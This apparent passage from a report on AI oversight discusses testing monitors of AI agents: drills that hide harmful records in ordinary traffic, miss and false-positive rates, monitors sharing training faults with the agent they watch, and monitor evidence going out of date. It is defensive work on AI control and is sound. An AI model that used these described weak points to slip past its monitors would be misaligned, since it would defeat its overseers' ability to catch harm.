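The developer would also need results for whole sequences of harmful acts, and evidence that an alarm leads to action before the damage is permanent. Drills can supply some of this evidence. A tester inserts a harmful record into ordinary traffic without warning the reviewers, then measures how long they take to respond and how often they dismiss the alarm. As with guards, the developer would need to report the false positive rate along with the miss rate.

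Monitors can be hard to trust because, as monika_j and Hobbhahn point out, companies often build them from their own internal models. A fault in training could then affect both the agent and the monitor. Using another developer's model would reduce this risk but might not remove it, since companies train on similar data. It would also show confidential work to a competitor's system. An older or simpler model may be easier to trust but worse at understanding what a newer agent is doing.

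This evidence goes out of date, because a better agent may do things the monitor has never seen, and a change to the monitor's model or instructions can alter its mistakes. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on. For example, a developer could run the same monitor tests on every new model before staff start using it, and decide beforehand what miss rate would keep the model out of use.
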